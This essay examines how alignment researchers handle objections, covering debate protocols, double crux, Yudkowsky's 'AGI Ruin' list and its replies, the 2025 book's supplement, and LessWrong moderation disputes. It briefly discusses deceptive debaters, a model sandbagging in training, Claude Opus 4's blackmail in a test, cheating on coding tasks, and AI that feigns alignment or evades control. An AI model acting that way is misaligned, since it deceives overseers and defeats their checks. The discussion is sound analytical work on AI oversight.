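The method depends on its central claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This is the opposite of Brandolini's law, but both could be true. Brandolini was describing situations where the person refuting a claim has to make the whole case to an audience. In a debate with a patient judge, the refuter only has to point to one false step, though the claim assumes that the refuter can find it.

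### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then both at OpenAI, reported in 2020 on debates in which people played the AI systems. One debater defended the correct answer to a question, such as a physics problem, and the other defended a wrong one, in front of a judge who knew less than they did. The researchers looked for ways the dishonest debater could win, changed the rules to prevent them and tried again. Because they were searching for weaknesses, their results don't give a reliable estimate of how often the honest debater wins.

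A dishonest debater could use an ambiguous word, wait for the honest debater to attack one meaning, and then claim to have intended the other. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't adjust its definitions in response. This is easy to arrange for an AI system. A human proposer can get some of the same protection by asking a critic to agree on a restatement before answering, as in triage.

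"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" reports no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody in the debate can locate. The dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion without knowing which step is wrong, and the honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake either. If the argument has 100 equally plausible steps and the honest debater has to challenge one, they will pick the flawed step only 1% of the time, so the judge will usually see the challenge fail.

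For example, suppose someone multiplies two secret primes, each several hundred digits long, and publishes only the result. The dishonest debater claims that this number has no factors except itself and 1. As proof, they divide the range of possible factors in half and claim that neither half contains one. The honest debater can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To win by narrowing, they would have to choose the correct half, then the correct half of that, about a thousand times in a row. No known method can do this on ordinary computers in a reasonable time.

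The honest debater could present the quick test as a separate argument. The dishonest debater would find no flaw in it, because it has none, but the judge would still have two arguments that had each survived a challenge. A rule against long arguments wouldn't help much, since many true conclusions need them. The judge also can't simply believe anyone who says, "There must be a mistake in there somewhere," because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

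Someone defending an alignment proposal can fairly ask a critic "Which step do you reject?", and a good answer saves both of them time. But a critic who can't name the step may still have good evidence that something is wrong. When titotal ran the AI 2027 model backwards, the strange result was a reason to distrust the model whether or not anyone could point to the faulty line of code.

### Prover-estimator debate

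Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a change to the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, argues for a conclusion. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A simplified round goes like this:

1. The prover breaks the main claim into smaller claims that together support it.
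2. The estimator gives a probability for each smaller claim.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim, until they reach one that a human can judge directly.
5. The judge's decision determines who gains and who loses.

The 100-step argument shows why this helps. The estimator knows that one step is false but not which, so it gives each a 99% probability of being true. Suppose the prover says whether a step's estimate is too low or too high, then gains the difference between the estimate and the truth if right and loses it if wrong. A prover who picks a step at random and calls its estimate too low has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99, so the average gain is zero. Calling the estimate too high also averages zero. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is therefore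 can't expect to gain, even if the estimator hasn't found the flaw either.

The small doubts still weaken the argument. If all 100 steps are necessary and the judge treats the doubts as independent, the conclusion has a probability of only 0.99^100, or about 37%. But the estimator can't defeat every argument just by giving low estimates. If it gave each step 50%, the prover could call any of those estimates too low and gain 0.49 on average.

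In human disputes, a sceptic can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing the case for it into many stages, giving each a modest probability and multiplying the probabilities. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Prover-estimator debate addresses this by letting the defender challenge whichever probability looks most unfair, and the sceptic loses if the judge agrees.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win without far more computing power than the opponent, but only under an assumption they call stability. A stable argument still supports its conclusion when the probabilities of its parts are slightly wrong. A chain of 100 essential steps isn't stable. Even if every step were true, an estimator who gave each one a probability of 99% would give the conclusion only 37%, and the prover could gain only 0.01 by correcting any one step. An argument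 with three independent lines of evidence, each sufficient on its own, hardly changes when each becomes 1% less certain.

The protocol therefore shifts some of the work to the prover, who has to find a stable argument for a true conclusion, and some true conclusions may not have one. The human judge must also be right about the small claims at the bottom of the argument, and training has to produce systems that play the game well. If a system deliberately avoided good strategies during training, the proof couldn't be used to predict its behavior.

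The 2025 paper contains proofs rather than experiments with trained models. Experiments on simpler forms of debate have had mixed results. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that reading a two-turn debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Language models acting as judges answered 76% correctly after a debate and 48% without one. But the debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Debates about future AI systems seldom have a text like that to settle them.

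A proposer can use the idea of stability without training anything. If a plan needs all 20 of its steps to work, a critic's small doubts about each step may together be enough to defeat it. Defending the steps one at a time is slow and may never be convincing. Adding an independent safeguard that would still be enough if several steps failed may take less work.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a US organisation that teaches reasoning skills, developed a method for two people who disagree and want to find out who is right. They narrow their disagreement to a double crux. A claim is a crux for you if changing your mind about it would change your mind about the main question. A double crux is a claim that the two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. It resembles a load-bearing claim, but it supports a person's belief rather than a proposal.

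The researcher with the honesty proposal and the commenter who doubted it could look for a double crux as follows:

1. Agree on the question, such as whether the method is worth testing on a larger model.
2. Separately write down what would change their minds.
3. Compare the lists and look for a claim that appears on both.
4. Check that claim, or repeat the process on it if it is still too big to check.

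The researcher might write that they would give up the method if a small model trained this way repeated the graders' mistakes. The commenter might write that they would drop the objection if it didn't. Both lists contain the claim that the model will repeat the graders' mistakes, so they can test it with an experiment. If the commenter thinks nothing about large models can be learned from small ones, the claim isn't a crux for them, and the researcher learns this before spending a week on the experiment.

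Debate and double crux both replace a broad disagreement with a smaller one, but they rely on different motives. AI safety via debate is meant to work even if one debater is trying to deceive the judge. Double crux has no judge, and each person has to report honestly what would change their mind. Someone who wanted to win could name a crux that nobody could test. Double crux is also harder to do in public, because an audience judging who wins can see admitting that a belief depends on one uncertain claim as a concession.

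The commenter who discussed evolution with Pope came close to finding a crux when they identified their disagreement over what counts as training. If humans were trained in the ancestral environment and are now "deployed" in the modern one, their love of ice cream is a warning that goals can change after training. If each person's life is a separate training run, people who are rewarded for eating ice cream will come to like it, and there is less to worry about. This disagreement matters a great deal to how each side uses the analogy, but it probably isn't a crux for whether AI will be catastrophic, since Pope had about 15 other objections to the podcast and Yudkowsky had a long list of other reasons for pessimism. Most people have several reasons for their views on a question that large, so a single double crux may not exist.

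Testing one claim from an argument may not settle even that claim. Pope described a dispute over whether training can produce "optimization demons", self-reinforcing patterns that exploit flaws in a search process and take it over. One LessWrong user built an example in which gradient descent produced such a pattern, but it was so unlike normal training that nobody knew whether it counted. About two and a half years later, somebody else increased the number of dimensions in the example from 16 to 1,000 and got very different results, which weakly suggested that the problem shrinks in larger systems. People also disagreed about what those results meant. Before running such an experiment, both sides should write down which results would change their minds and by how much, because afterwards either can decide that the test was too unrealistic to matter.

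## Publishing answers that can be reused

A proposer who has answered an objection will often meet it again from someone who never saw the answer. A standing answer is a published reply to such a recurring objection. Its author writes it carefully once, then links to it whenever someone raises the same point.

### When a standing answer pays off

Suppose a standing answer takes 10 hours to write and replaces individual replies that take 30 minutes each. Ignoring upkeep and the time needed to post a link, it pays off after 10 / 0.5 = 20 uses. In practice, the proposer also has to read each new objection and find the right link. Some links won't address what the critic meant, and the proposer then has to write the individual reply after all. The break-even becomes:

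N = W / (h × t − f)

- N is the number of uses needed.
- W is the time needed to write the standing answer, here 600 minutes.
- h is the share of links that settle the objection.
- t is the time an individual reply would take, here 30 minutes.
- f is the time needed to find and post the link, say 2 minutes.

| Links that settle the objection | Uses needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 22 |
| 75% | 30 |
| 50% | 47 |
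| 25% | 110 |

Upkeep can cancel the saving. If every link works and people raise the objection ten times a year, the answer saves 4 hours 40 minutes a year. If keeping it up to date takes two hours a year, it makes up for the initial time spent on it in just under four years. With only four uses a year, it saves less time than the upkeep takes.

Some of the time the proposer saves is time that critics then spend reading. At the earlier pace of 500 words an hour for careful explanation, a 30-minute reply has 250 words and a 10-hour answer has 5,000. At 250 words a minute, the reply takes one minute to read and the longer answer takes 20, so 20 critics would together spend 6 hours 40 minutes reading the longer answer. Linking to the one relevant passage avoids most of that reading. However, the calculation leaves out the time saved when people find the answer before objecting or link to it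 on the proposer's behalf.

Published answers work best against objections that seldom change. The TalkOrigins Archive, a website that defends evolution, has an index of hundreds of creationist claims. Each entry has a code and gives one claim, sources where creationists have made it, and a response. Someone who hears that the second law of thermodynamics rules out evolution can link to the entry, which explains that order can increase on a planet that gets energy from the Sun. Creationists have used this argument for decades, so the entry has had plenty of time to save more work than it took to write. An objection to an alignment proposal may concern a training method that developers abandon after two years, which leaves less time to reuse the answer.

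### Muehlhauser's point-by-point reply

In his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which prompted the tool AI exchange, Holden Karnofsky also questioned the institute's competence and whether donors should support it. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, worked through the whole critique in order and then summarised his reply.

He dealt with some points quickly. On tool AI, he briefly summarized Yudkowsky's answer and linked to it. He argued that Karnofsky's first objection, about how hard it would be to build an AI that reliably served human values, depended on the second, about tool AI, so the same answer covered both. He also conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it lacked impressive endorsements and that many of the criticisms of its past management were valid.

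Other answers were unfinished. Muehlhauser left part of Karnofsky's argument about tiny probabilities of enormous benefits to be answered in a forthcoming post by someone else. He gave his broad case for worrying about AI as an outline of a paper that the institute hadn't had the resources to write. He said that writing up hundreds of arguments and replies clearly took a lot of work, and that even Nick Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence would cover only a small part of what the institute's researchers and their colleagues had worked out in conversation.

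To deal with follow-up questions, Muehlhauser promised that he or a colleague would answer every comment that followed a template. The commenter had to begin with a short paragraph that made sense to someone who hadn't read the post. In his example, the commenter quotes the claims in question, then says what they seem to imply and what they leave out. Further details went in later paragraphs, and each question needed its own comment so that people could vote on it separately. Anyone who ignored the rules would probably get no reply.

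The template made critics do work the proposer usually does, such as finding the claim that an objection challenges. It also made the answers easier to reuse. Muehlhauser said the institute might use the exchanges in a comprehensive FAQ.

A point-by-point reply can answer most of a critic's objections and still leave the underlying disagreement largely unresolved. Karnofsky appreciated Muehlhauser's reply but wasn't persuaded. He agreed that several of his criticisms had less force if the institute's mission was broad, but said that a broad mission also required stronger evidence that the organisation was exceptional. He guessed much of the remaining disagreement came from deeper differences, such as whether to compare the institute with every charity or only with others working on AI risk. Muehlhauser had included a section on why people care so much about existential risk, but Karnofsky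 rejected its central claim.

### Yudkowsky's list of 43 lethalities

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists 43 reasons not to expect humanity to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level. The first nine are arguments that the problem is unavoidable and that the first serious failure would be fatal. Items 10 to 36 cover technical difficulties, and the last seven are criticisms of the field and the world's preparations. Yudkowsky later told Quintin Pope to choose an item from this list.

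In the preamble to "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky says he had failed several times to write a well-organised version. Readers had different reasons for optimism and wanted different points addressed first, and some were loudly upset when he began elsewhere. He gave up and published what he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants", because the alternative was publishing nothing.

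Three more points, numbered −3 to −1, come before item 1 and mostly answer misreadings. Yudkowsky would count any survivors as success, and he isn't asking for proof that an AI is safe or for perfect agreement with human values. He also doesn't claim that alignment is impossible in principle, and thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he assumes that readers already accept two basic ideas, and says anyone who doesn't needs a different introduction.

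The list is a reusable answer to optimistic proposals. Yudkowsky writes that item 10 alone defeats many naive ones. He argues there that developers can't train an AI by letting it do lethally dangerous things and correcting it afterwards, so whatever makes it safe in training has to keep working in much more dangerous conditions. In item 43, he complains that the world leaves "one tired guy with health problems" to point out lethal problems. Like the reviewers in the ELK contest, he had many proposals to answer. Because the items are numbered, other people can answer some proposals for him by citing an item.

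One person who regularly cited the list found it too long and too focused on technical problems for explaining the basics, so they wrote a new list of ten points. Another reader reorganised the original in *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* to make it quicker to consult. A commenter suggested changes to suit tech executives and military leaders, including deleting the section on the "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for an action that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. The summary's writer kept the section but removed Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

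That made the summary less alarming but also removed the example Yudkowsky uses to indicate roughly how powerful an AI would have to be. He doesn't advocate burning GPUs, but he tests proposals by asking whether they could align a system capable of it. A critic who read only the summary could reasonably object that the required level of power was vague.

### How other researchers answered the list

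That same month, Christiano (2022) replied to Yudkowsky's 43 items in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He followed his own order and cited only four of Yudkowsky's items by number (11, 13, 35 and 41). He said that the post was not exhaustive and that he had mostly stated the disagreements without arguing for them. Writing the reply this way saved him a lot of work, but readers who wanted his opinion of a particular item often had to guess which of his points applied.

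The agreements are useful because they show the limits of the disagreements. Christiano agrees that AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that no current plan is especially likely to work without a lot of iteration. A reader who saw only the 27 disagreements might have taken him for an optimist. *IABIED Misc. Discussion Thread* relays a similar complaint that some reviewers of Yudkowsky's later book who consider AI extinction a significant risk listed only their disagreements, without first saying how bad they think the situation is.

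Christiano also says that most of his points aren't part of his central hopes for alignment, so Yudkowsky could have refuted many of them without changing Christiano's mind about the main question. Christiano doesn't specify in the list which refutations would have changed it.

Numbering made Christiano's list easy to check. One commenter agreed with nearly all of it and needed to discuss only seven numbered points. Christiano conceded one of them. His post had said that AI systems would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before they needed a superhuman understanding of much of the world, and he marked the words about obsolescence as retracted.

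When Yudkowsky's list came out, another commenter privately wrote a list of disagreements with it. The commenter later compared these with Christiano's, found 11 points on both lists and wrote out three that Christiano had missed. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree until Christiano did. At least two people had separately worked out the same 11 objections. If the commenter had published first, Christiano could have linked to some of them and spent the time saved on arguments.

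*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022) covers the list item by item. Eight members of the team rated the arguments from "agree" to "disagree" and added comments. Of the 43 items, they mostly agreed with nine, mostly disagreed with four and were most divided over 16. They reduced the most controversial arguments to seven questions, such as whether AI capabilities will increase smoothly and whether AI systems will become useful for alignment before they become good at deception. Someone who wants to change the team's mind can start with these questions instead of going through the whole list.

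The ratings are hard to interpret. The team found that people often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger it implied. A single score couldn't record both judgments, and the team concluded that they should have collected two. Some people rated Yudkowsky's original wording, while others rated one- or two-sentence summaries. The ratings are also anonymous, and each row of the tables is sorted from agreement to disagreement, so the columns don't correspond to people. Readers can't tell whether someone who rejected one item also rejected another that depends on it.

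Many of the items are connected. Item 6 is the claim that somebody has to use an AGI to carry out a pivotal act. Several team members objected to the idea of a single dramatic action by a small group, because governments and companies might end the danger by cooperating. The same objection, or a dispute about what "pivotal act" means, comes up again under items 7, 9, 11 and 30. A table with one row per item makes these look like five separate disagreements, but settling one might settle most of the others.

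In one case, a standing answer clearly saved work. In item 3, Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try", because an AI capable of killing everyone won't give people a second chance. Christiano accepted this claim but rejected another, that nobody can learn about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. His first disagreement was that Yudkowsky often slides from the first claim to the second. Less than two months later, two members of the DeepMind team wrote that they mostly agreed with item 3 but found it misleading, and referred readers to "Paul's Disagreement #1", which has a full paragraph on this distinction.

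But none of these replies became the accepted answer to the whole list. More than 100 later posts and comments link to the list, counting copies on different sites, and people were still publishing new lists of disagreements in September 2024.

### The 2025 book and its online supplement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Soares writes in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that it is for a general audience and has about 60,000 words. The book argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone will die.

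An online supplement answers objections the book doesn't have room for. MIRI's communications team assembled a page for each chapter, with answers to common questions and longer discussions of the background. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the book contains the entire core argument and they don't intend anyone to read the supplement from start to finish. Readers are meant to look up a particular question, and can submit one if they don't find it.

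The pages also list questions that they leave to the book. *Resources for Chapter 1* names three, including whether there is a practical limit to how smart something can get. *Resources for Chapter 2* names four more, such as how developers "grow" current AI systems. These lists save readers from searching the pages for answers that aren't there. But someone who raises one of those questions in a comment thread may not own the book, and a link to the supplement would only refer them to it.

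Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, found the book itself difficult to answer. They co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They wanted to reply to those critics but could find no standard version of the argument, so they chose the book as the closest thing to one. They complained that it relies on parables, doesn't state its premises clearly and makes no predictions testable on existing systems. In the chapter on why AI systems will have the wrong goals, they found a fictional dialogue of about 800 words and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but almost no empirical research.

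Other reviewers had similar trouble. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but significantly less coherent, and said it doesn't fully explain some of its premises. Kraus (2025) put his own reconstruction of the argument in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. When reviewers have to reconstruct an argument, each may produce a different version. The 2022 list was rambling, but critics could say which item they rejected.

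The supplement gave Barnett and colleagues something more specific to criticise. It lists six kinds of behaviour as evidence that AI systems have "alien drives". The six include blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on coding tasks, and the antisemitic outbursts of xAI's Grok. Barnett and colleagues replied that all six are recognisably human, and rare. One reader answered that goals don't have to be alien to be dangerous, because a single human who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster by pursuing selfish goals. That warning seems right, but the reader is no longer defending the claim that the six examples were meant to support. Barnett and colleagues could also have replied with an argument from their review, that if Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, they should accept equally intelligent AIs with similar morals.

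Yudkowsky and Soares had answered some of the objections in advance. They argued that a chatbot's friendly behaviour is weak evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to work is planning to poison everyone. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since nobody has trained the colleague to appear generous. But their more general complaint is reasonable. If neither good nor bad behaviour by current systems could count against a theory, its supporters should say what could. Christiano had asked for something similar in 2022, when he offered to make predictions on any question that Yudkowsky thought would favour his own views.

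The supplement also addresses the objection that AI might improve slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes. It compares AI systems to dragons that people try to enslave and that will roast their captors once mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues replied that nobody knows whether slow growth would make dragons safer, while developers have made language models more controllable by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. They expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world, which is roughly how they see Microsoft today. The dispute is about whether lessons from that period will still apply afterwards. The dragon analogy assumes they won't, and experience with language models so far isn't enough to show otherwise.

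Readers are more likely to make that comparison if someone puts both texts in the same place. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a reading list from an organisation that gives career advice, links to the supplement and to three critiques of the book, one of them by Barnett and colleagues. Anyone who publishes a standing answer could do the same by linking to the best objection they know of.

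A developer can also ask a few reviewers for objections instead of waiting for everyone's. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work or evade control, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed it. Both documents are public, so readers can see who the reviewers were and what they challenged. This approach keeps the number of objections manageable and gives reviewers enough time and access to state them precisely. But outsiders have to trust that the developer chose reviewers who were able and willing to find serious flaws. A blogger with a new alignment proposal will also rarely have an organisation like METR to ask.

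### How standing answers fail

Links to an answer keep working after the answer goes out of date. MIRI published a later edition of Yudkowsky's list, which cites a 2023 statement on extinction risk. It drops the complaint about readers wanting different points first and explains the basic ideas that the original told people to learn elsewhere. It also keeps the original numbers, at least for the items that other people cite most, so a reference to item 3 still leads to the right argument. But the revision was uneven: "pivotal act" became "pivotal use" in item 6 but not in item 11, and item 7 still describes letting GPT-4 loose on Twitter as something that "will be cool", although OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

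Items 3, 11 and 13 also make the same arguments as before, and none of them mentions Christiano's objections. A newcomer who follows a link to item 13 learns that many alignment problems won't appear until AI systems are dangerous, but not that Christiano thinks researchers could study the item's main example, an AI that pretends to be aligned, in advance. Reviewing each of the 43 items for 15 minutes a year would take nearly 11 hours, about as long as writing one new standing answer. An author who doesn't have that much time could date each answer and link to the main objections without replying to them.

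Links can also fail to answer the objection. Under a copy of Barnett and colleagues' review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had anticipated people who accept only empirical evidence, and linked to a page about logical rudeness. The person who posted the copy asked what other evidence the commenter had in mind. The commenter repeated that the review dismissed arguments for not being empirical and quoted three phrases from it. Eventually a different commenter argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are very capable, so people have to reason about it before they can observe it.

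Even that didn't fully address Barnett and colleagues. They had written that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing superintelligence, and were asking for a theory that also made testable predictions about weaker systems. The link took a few seconds to post, but other people had to work out what it was supposed to prove. A commenter who adds one sentence saying which claim a link answers, and asks whether that was the critic's point, will usually notice a mismatch before posting.

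Replying to a short objection with a link to a long index can leave the critic in the same position as a speaker facing a Gish gallop, with more claims than they have time to answer. If a critic needed 50 minutes to answer each of the 43 items on Yudkowsky's list, the whole list would take almost 36 hours. If eight people each rated all 43 items at two minutes per item, they would still spend more than 11 hours in total. Yudkowsky didn't write the list to exhaust anyone, and complained of exhaustion himself.

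The person posting the link can prevent this by choosing one item and accepting that the critic only has to answer that one. Whoever writes an index can help by marking the items its conclusion depends on. Yudkowsky partly did this in item 3, where he writes that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. A critic with one hour should probably start there, but the sentence is in the middle of a long paragraph, and nothing at the top of the list points to it.

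## Changing what it costs to object

Merging duplicates, sampling and publishing standing answers all help a proposer handle objections. A forum's moderators can also set rules that change how many objections arrive and who does the work of handling them. Nearly every rule that saves proposers time takes time from somebody else or keeps some objections from readers.

| Rule | Who saves time | Who spends time or loses something |
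|---|---|---|
| Authors moderate their own threads | The author | Excluded critics, and readers who miss their objections |
| Critics may post only a few comments | The author and people reading the thread | Critics, who have to choose what to say |
| Critics have to follow a template | The author | Critics, who have to find the claim they are challenging |
| Votes decide the order of comments | Readers | Voters, who have to judge the comments |
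| Critics pay a deposit | The author | Critics, and whoever decides on refunds |
| Moderators ban a critic from the site | Authors and, eventually, moderators | The critic, and readers who found the criticism useful |

Luke Muehlhauser's template for questions about his reply to Karnofsky is an example of the third rule. If a template adds five minutes to each of 40 objections and takes ten minutes off each answer, the critics spend an extra 3 hours 20 minutes and the proposer saves 6 hours 40 minutes. But some critics will stay silent rather than spend the extra five minutes, and one of them may have noticed a fatal flaw.

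### Charging critics

A forum could make critics pay a deposit and refund it if the objection is right. With a $10 deposit, a careful critic who is right 30% of the time loses an average of $7 per objection, and a careless one who is right 2% of the time loses $9.80. The deposit discourages both almost equally, since even careful critics are usually wrong. Refunding it for any objection worth answering would work better. If 80% of the careful critic's objections and 20% of the careless critic's met that standard, the careful critic would lose an average of $2 per objection and the careless one $8. But somebody would have to judge which objections meet the standard, and at ten minutes each, judging 40 takes 6 hours 40 minutes, a fifth of the time needed to answer them.

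A deposit also gives nobody a reason to object. Careful criticism is already scarce, and most of the benefit goes to people other than the critic. The forum could therefore add a reward for objections that turn out to be right. A critic who cared only about money would then object when:

p > (D + w) / (B + D)

- p is the probability that the objection is right.
- D is the deposit, which the critic loses if the objection is wrong.
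- w is the value of the time the critic spends on it.
- B is the reward.

Suppose the reward is $500, the amount AI 2027's forecasters paid titotal, and the critic values their time at $20 an hour. The table shows the minimum chance of being right that makes an objection worth submitting.

| Time spent on the objection | No deposit | $50 deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Five hours | 20% | 27% |
| Three minutes, with a language model | 0.2% | 9% |

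Without a deposit, a critic who uses a language model breaks even when one objection in 500 is right. A $50 deposit raises that threshold more than fortyfold, but raises it by only about a third for a critic who does five hours of careful work. The deposit would still exclude people who can't spare the money or don't trust the judge.

### LessWrong's first remedies

LessWrong has tried several of the other rules, and much of the argument about them has concerned Said Achmiz, the prolific commenter who argued that authors must answer simple requests for a definition or an example. The fullest accounts of the dispute are *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, in which Oliver Habryka, the site's head administrator, announced a three-year ban in August 2025, and *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (Davis, 2026), a long defence of Achmiz by his friend Zack Davis.

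Since 2018, LessWrong authors have been able to ban individual users from commenting on their posts. They need 50 karma (points earned from other users' votes) to do this on a personal blog post and 2,000 on a front-page post. These bans protect an author without affecting anyone else's posts, but they also let the author argue without opposition. Duncan Sabien, a prolific writer, published a post denouncing a style of criticism that he thought destroyed collaborative discussion. Raymond Arnold, a moderator, considered the post a thinly veiled attack on Achmiz, who couldn't reply because Sabien had banned him. Arnold leaned towards making authors accept comments from everyone on posts that might change the site's norms.

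In 2023, Arnold ruled on the wider conflict between the two men. He suspended both until they agreed on a solution with the moderators, allowing each only two comments about the verdict in the meantime. They could credibly commit to changing their behaviour, accept a technical limit or keep to their own posts. Arnold thought most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and his first couple on a post tended to be worthwhile, but that the long exchanges that followed caused harm. Achmiz ended up with a limit of three comments per post per week for three months.

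A limit like this works best when each reply draws many new objections. Suppose each of 40 critics raises one objection and may post at most three comments, including the first. If each reply draws an average of 0.9 new objections, the proposer writes 40 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9²), or about 108 replies. At 50 minutes per reply, that takes 90 hours, compared with 333 without a limit. If each reply draws an average of 0.5, the limit reduces the work only from 67 hours to 58. The limit doesn't restrict a critic who leaves one demanding question on every post.

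### Why Habryka banned Achmiz

Habryka says Achmiz improved for a while and then went back to criticising authors for using their moderation powers. In July 2025, an author banned Achmiz from his posts. Achmiz discussed the ban on his own page, where, according to Habryka, he and others called the author a coward. A separate argument about whether authors should have this power grew to about 61,000 words. Habryka announced the site-wide ban the following month.

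Habryka based the decision on a pattern across many threads. In his account, a critic who asks an author a question has little to lose. The critic can take credit for drawing out a useful explanation if the author answers well, or for exposing a weak idea if not. The critic can also leave at any time, while the author feels obliged to reply. Deep in a thread, where few people still vote, the author's replies lose votes and Achmiz's gain them unless the moderators step in, and the author may mistake this for the opinion of the whole site. Habryka said he doesn't look at data on who votes and wasn't confident about the part about voting.

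Habryka also complained that Achmiz's questions were ambiguous. A request for examples could come from curiosity or imply that the author had none, and when people objected to the implication, Achmiz denied making one. Habryka argued that the harder it is to catch someone doing something, the harsher the punishment should be. If moderators can prove only one case in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times what the offender gains to deter the offense. This is a standard argument in the economics of crime, but it fits ambiguous comments badly because moderators are also more likely to punish an innocent person when misconduct is hard to prove, and a harsher penalty makes that mistake more serious.

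Authors could in principle ignore Achmiz. Habryka thought this rarely worked, because most authors never read the threads where moderators had said that nobody has to reply.

The moderators were also losing patience. Habryka wrote that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented. Four of the disputes about Achmiz ran to roughly 192,000 words, which would take almost 13 hours to read. Habryka still credited him with helping keep LessWrong from becoming like a professional network, where people avoid saying anything bad about each other. He also said the moderators had tolerated more from Achmiz because of the websites he built for the community, including GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading LessWrong.

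### Achmiz's reply

Habryka compared Achmiz to someone at a seminar who keeps using up time with questions the speaker can easily answer. Achmiz replied that the comparison holds only if his questions were easy. He invited readers to find every comment in which he had asked for examples and count how often somebody readily gave some. If authors usually couldn't, he may have been finding real gaps in their posts. The count would fairly test whether his questions were easy, but it wouldn't explain why nobody answered some of them, since an author may have had no examples or no time.

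Achmiz also denied leaving the work to other people. In the thread that Habryka used as an illustration, Achmiz counted more than a dozen further comments of his own, totalling almost 6,000 words. At 500 words an hour, the pace used earlier for careful explanation, they would have taken him almost 12 hours to write. Davis found that Habryka had called one of them "a great comment" at the time and had suggested turning it into a post. Achmiz also said that the moderators had started the huge threads about his behaviour and largely kept them going.

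Habryka and Achmiz also argued at length about whether Achmiz had driven authors away. Habryka claimed that many top authors cited Achmiz as a main reason for not posting. Achmiz said he knew of no case where this had turned out to be true. Habryka then found a comment in which Sabien said he had published an essay elsewhere because he couldn't keep Achmiz out of the discussion on LessWrong.

Davis checked two more of the names Habryka had given. The blogger Scott Alexander told Davis he had no direct opinion of Achmiz. When Habryka replied that he and Alexander had discussed Achmiz in about 2019, Alexander said he didn't remember but basically trusted Habryka. Jacob Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz became positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Davis concluded that Sabien was the only unambiguous example.

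But Arnold had recalled seven complaints in 2023 from experienced users outside the moderation team. One said Achmiz was the reason they had left, and three or four others described him as a central example of a pattern that made them take part less. Outsiders can't check private complaints. People who leave a site quietly seldom say why in public, so the shortage of public examples is only weak evidence against Habryka. He said he would have made the same decision without any complaints.

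Achmiz proposed several alternatives to a ban, including a way to ignore users, sections of the site with different standards of rigour, and explicit rules against certain kinds of comment. Habryka answered that his announcement contained explicit rules. One is that commenters are partly responsible for what many readers consistently take them to imply, and another is that they should not win arguments by outlasting everyone else. Both rules leave a lot to the moderators' judgment.

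### Davis's defence

Davis agrees that asking a question usually takes less work than answering it, but thinks this is irrelevant. An honest author wants to find mistakes, so a persistent critic is checking the author's work for free. An unanswered question harms the author only if readers credit the critic for asking it, and readers can downvote questions that aren't worth answering. Davis adds that authors are rewarded for the extra work, since thorough answers often get a lot of karma and probing questions rarely do.

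How good this bargain is for the author depends on how often the critic's objections are sound. If each objection takes 50 minutes to answer and 30% are sound, the author spends an average of 2 hours 47 minutes for each sound one. If only 2% are sound, the author spends nearly 42 hours, and karma doesn't give that time back. Davis's argument works well when readers can recognise a bad question before anyone answers it, but on many conceptual questions in alignment, most of the effort goes into working out whether the question is bad.

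His argument about alternatives is stronger. Eight users had already banned Achmiz from their own posts, and anyone else with enough karma could have done the same without taking his comments away from other authors. One person who complained about Achmiz opposed banning anyone from the whole site for making them uncomfortable, and another thought bans by individual authors were a good solution. Habryka answered that Achmiz discouraged authors from using these bans by arguing that authors who did so deserved criticism.

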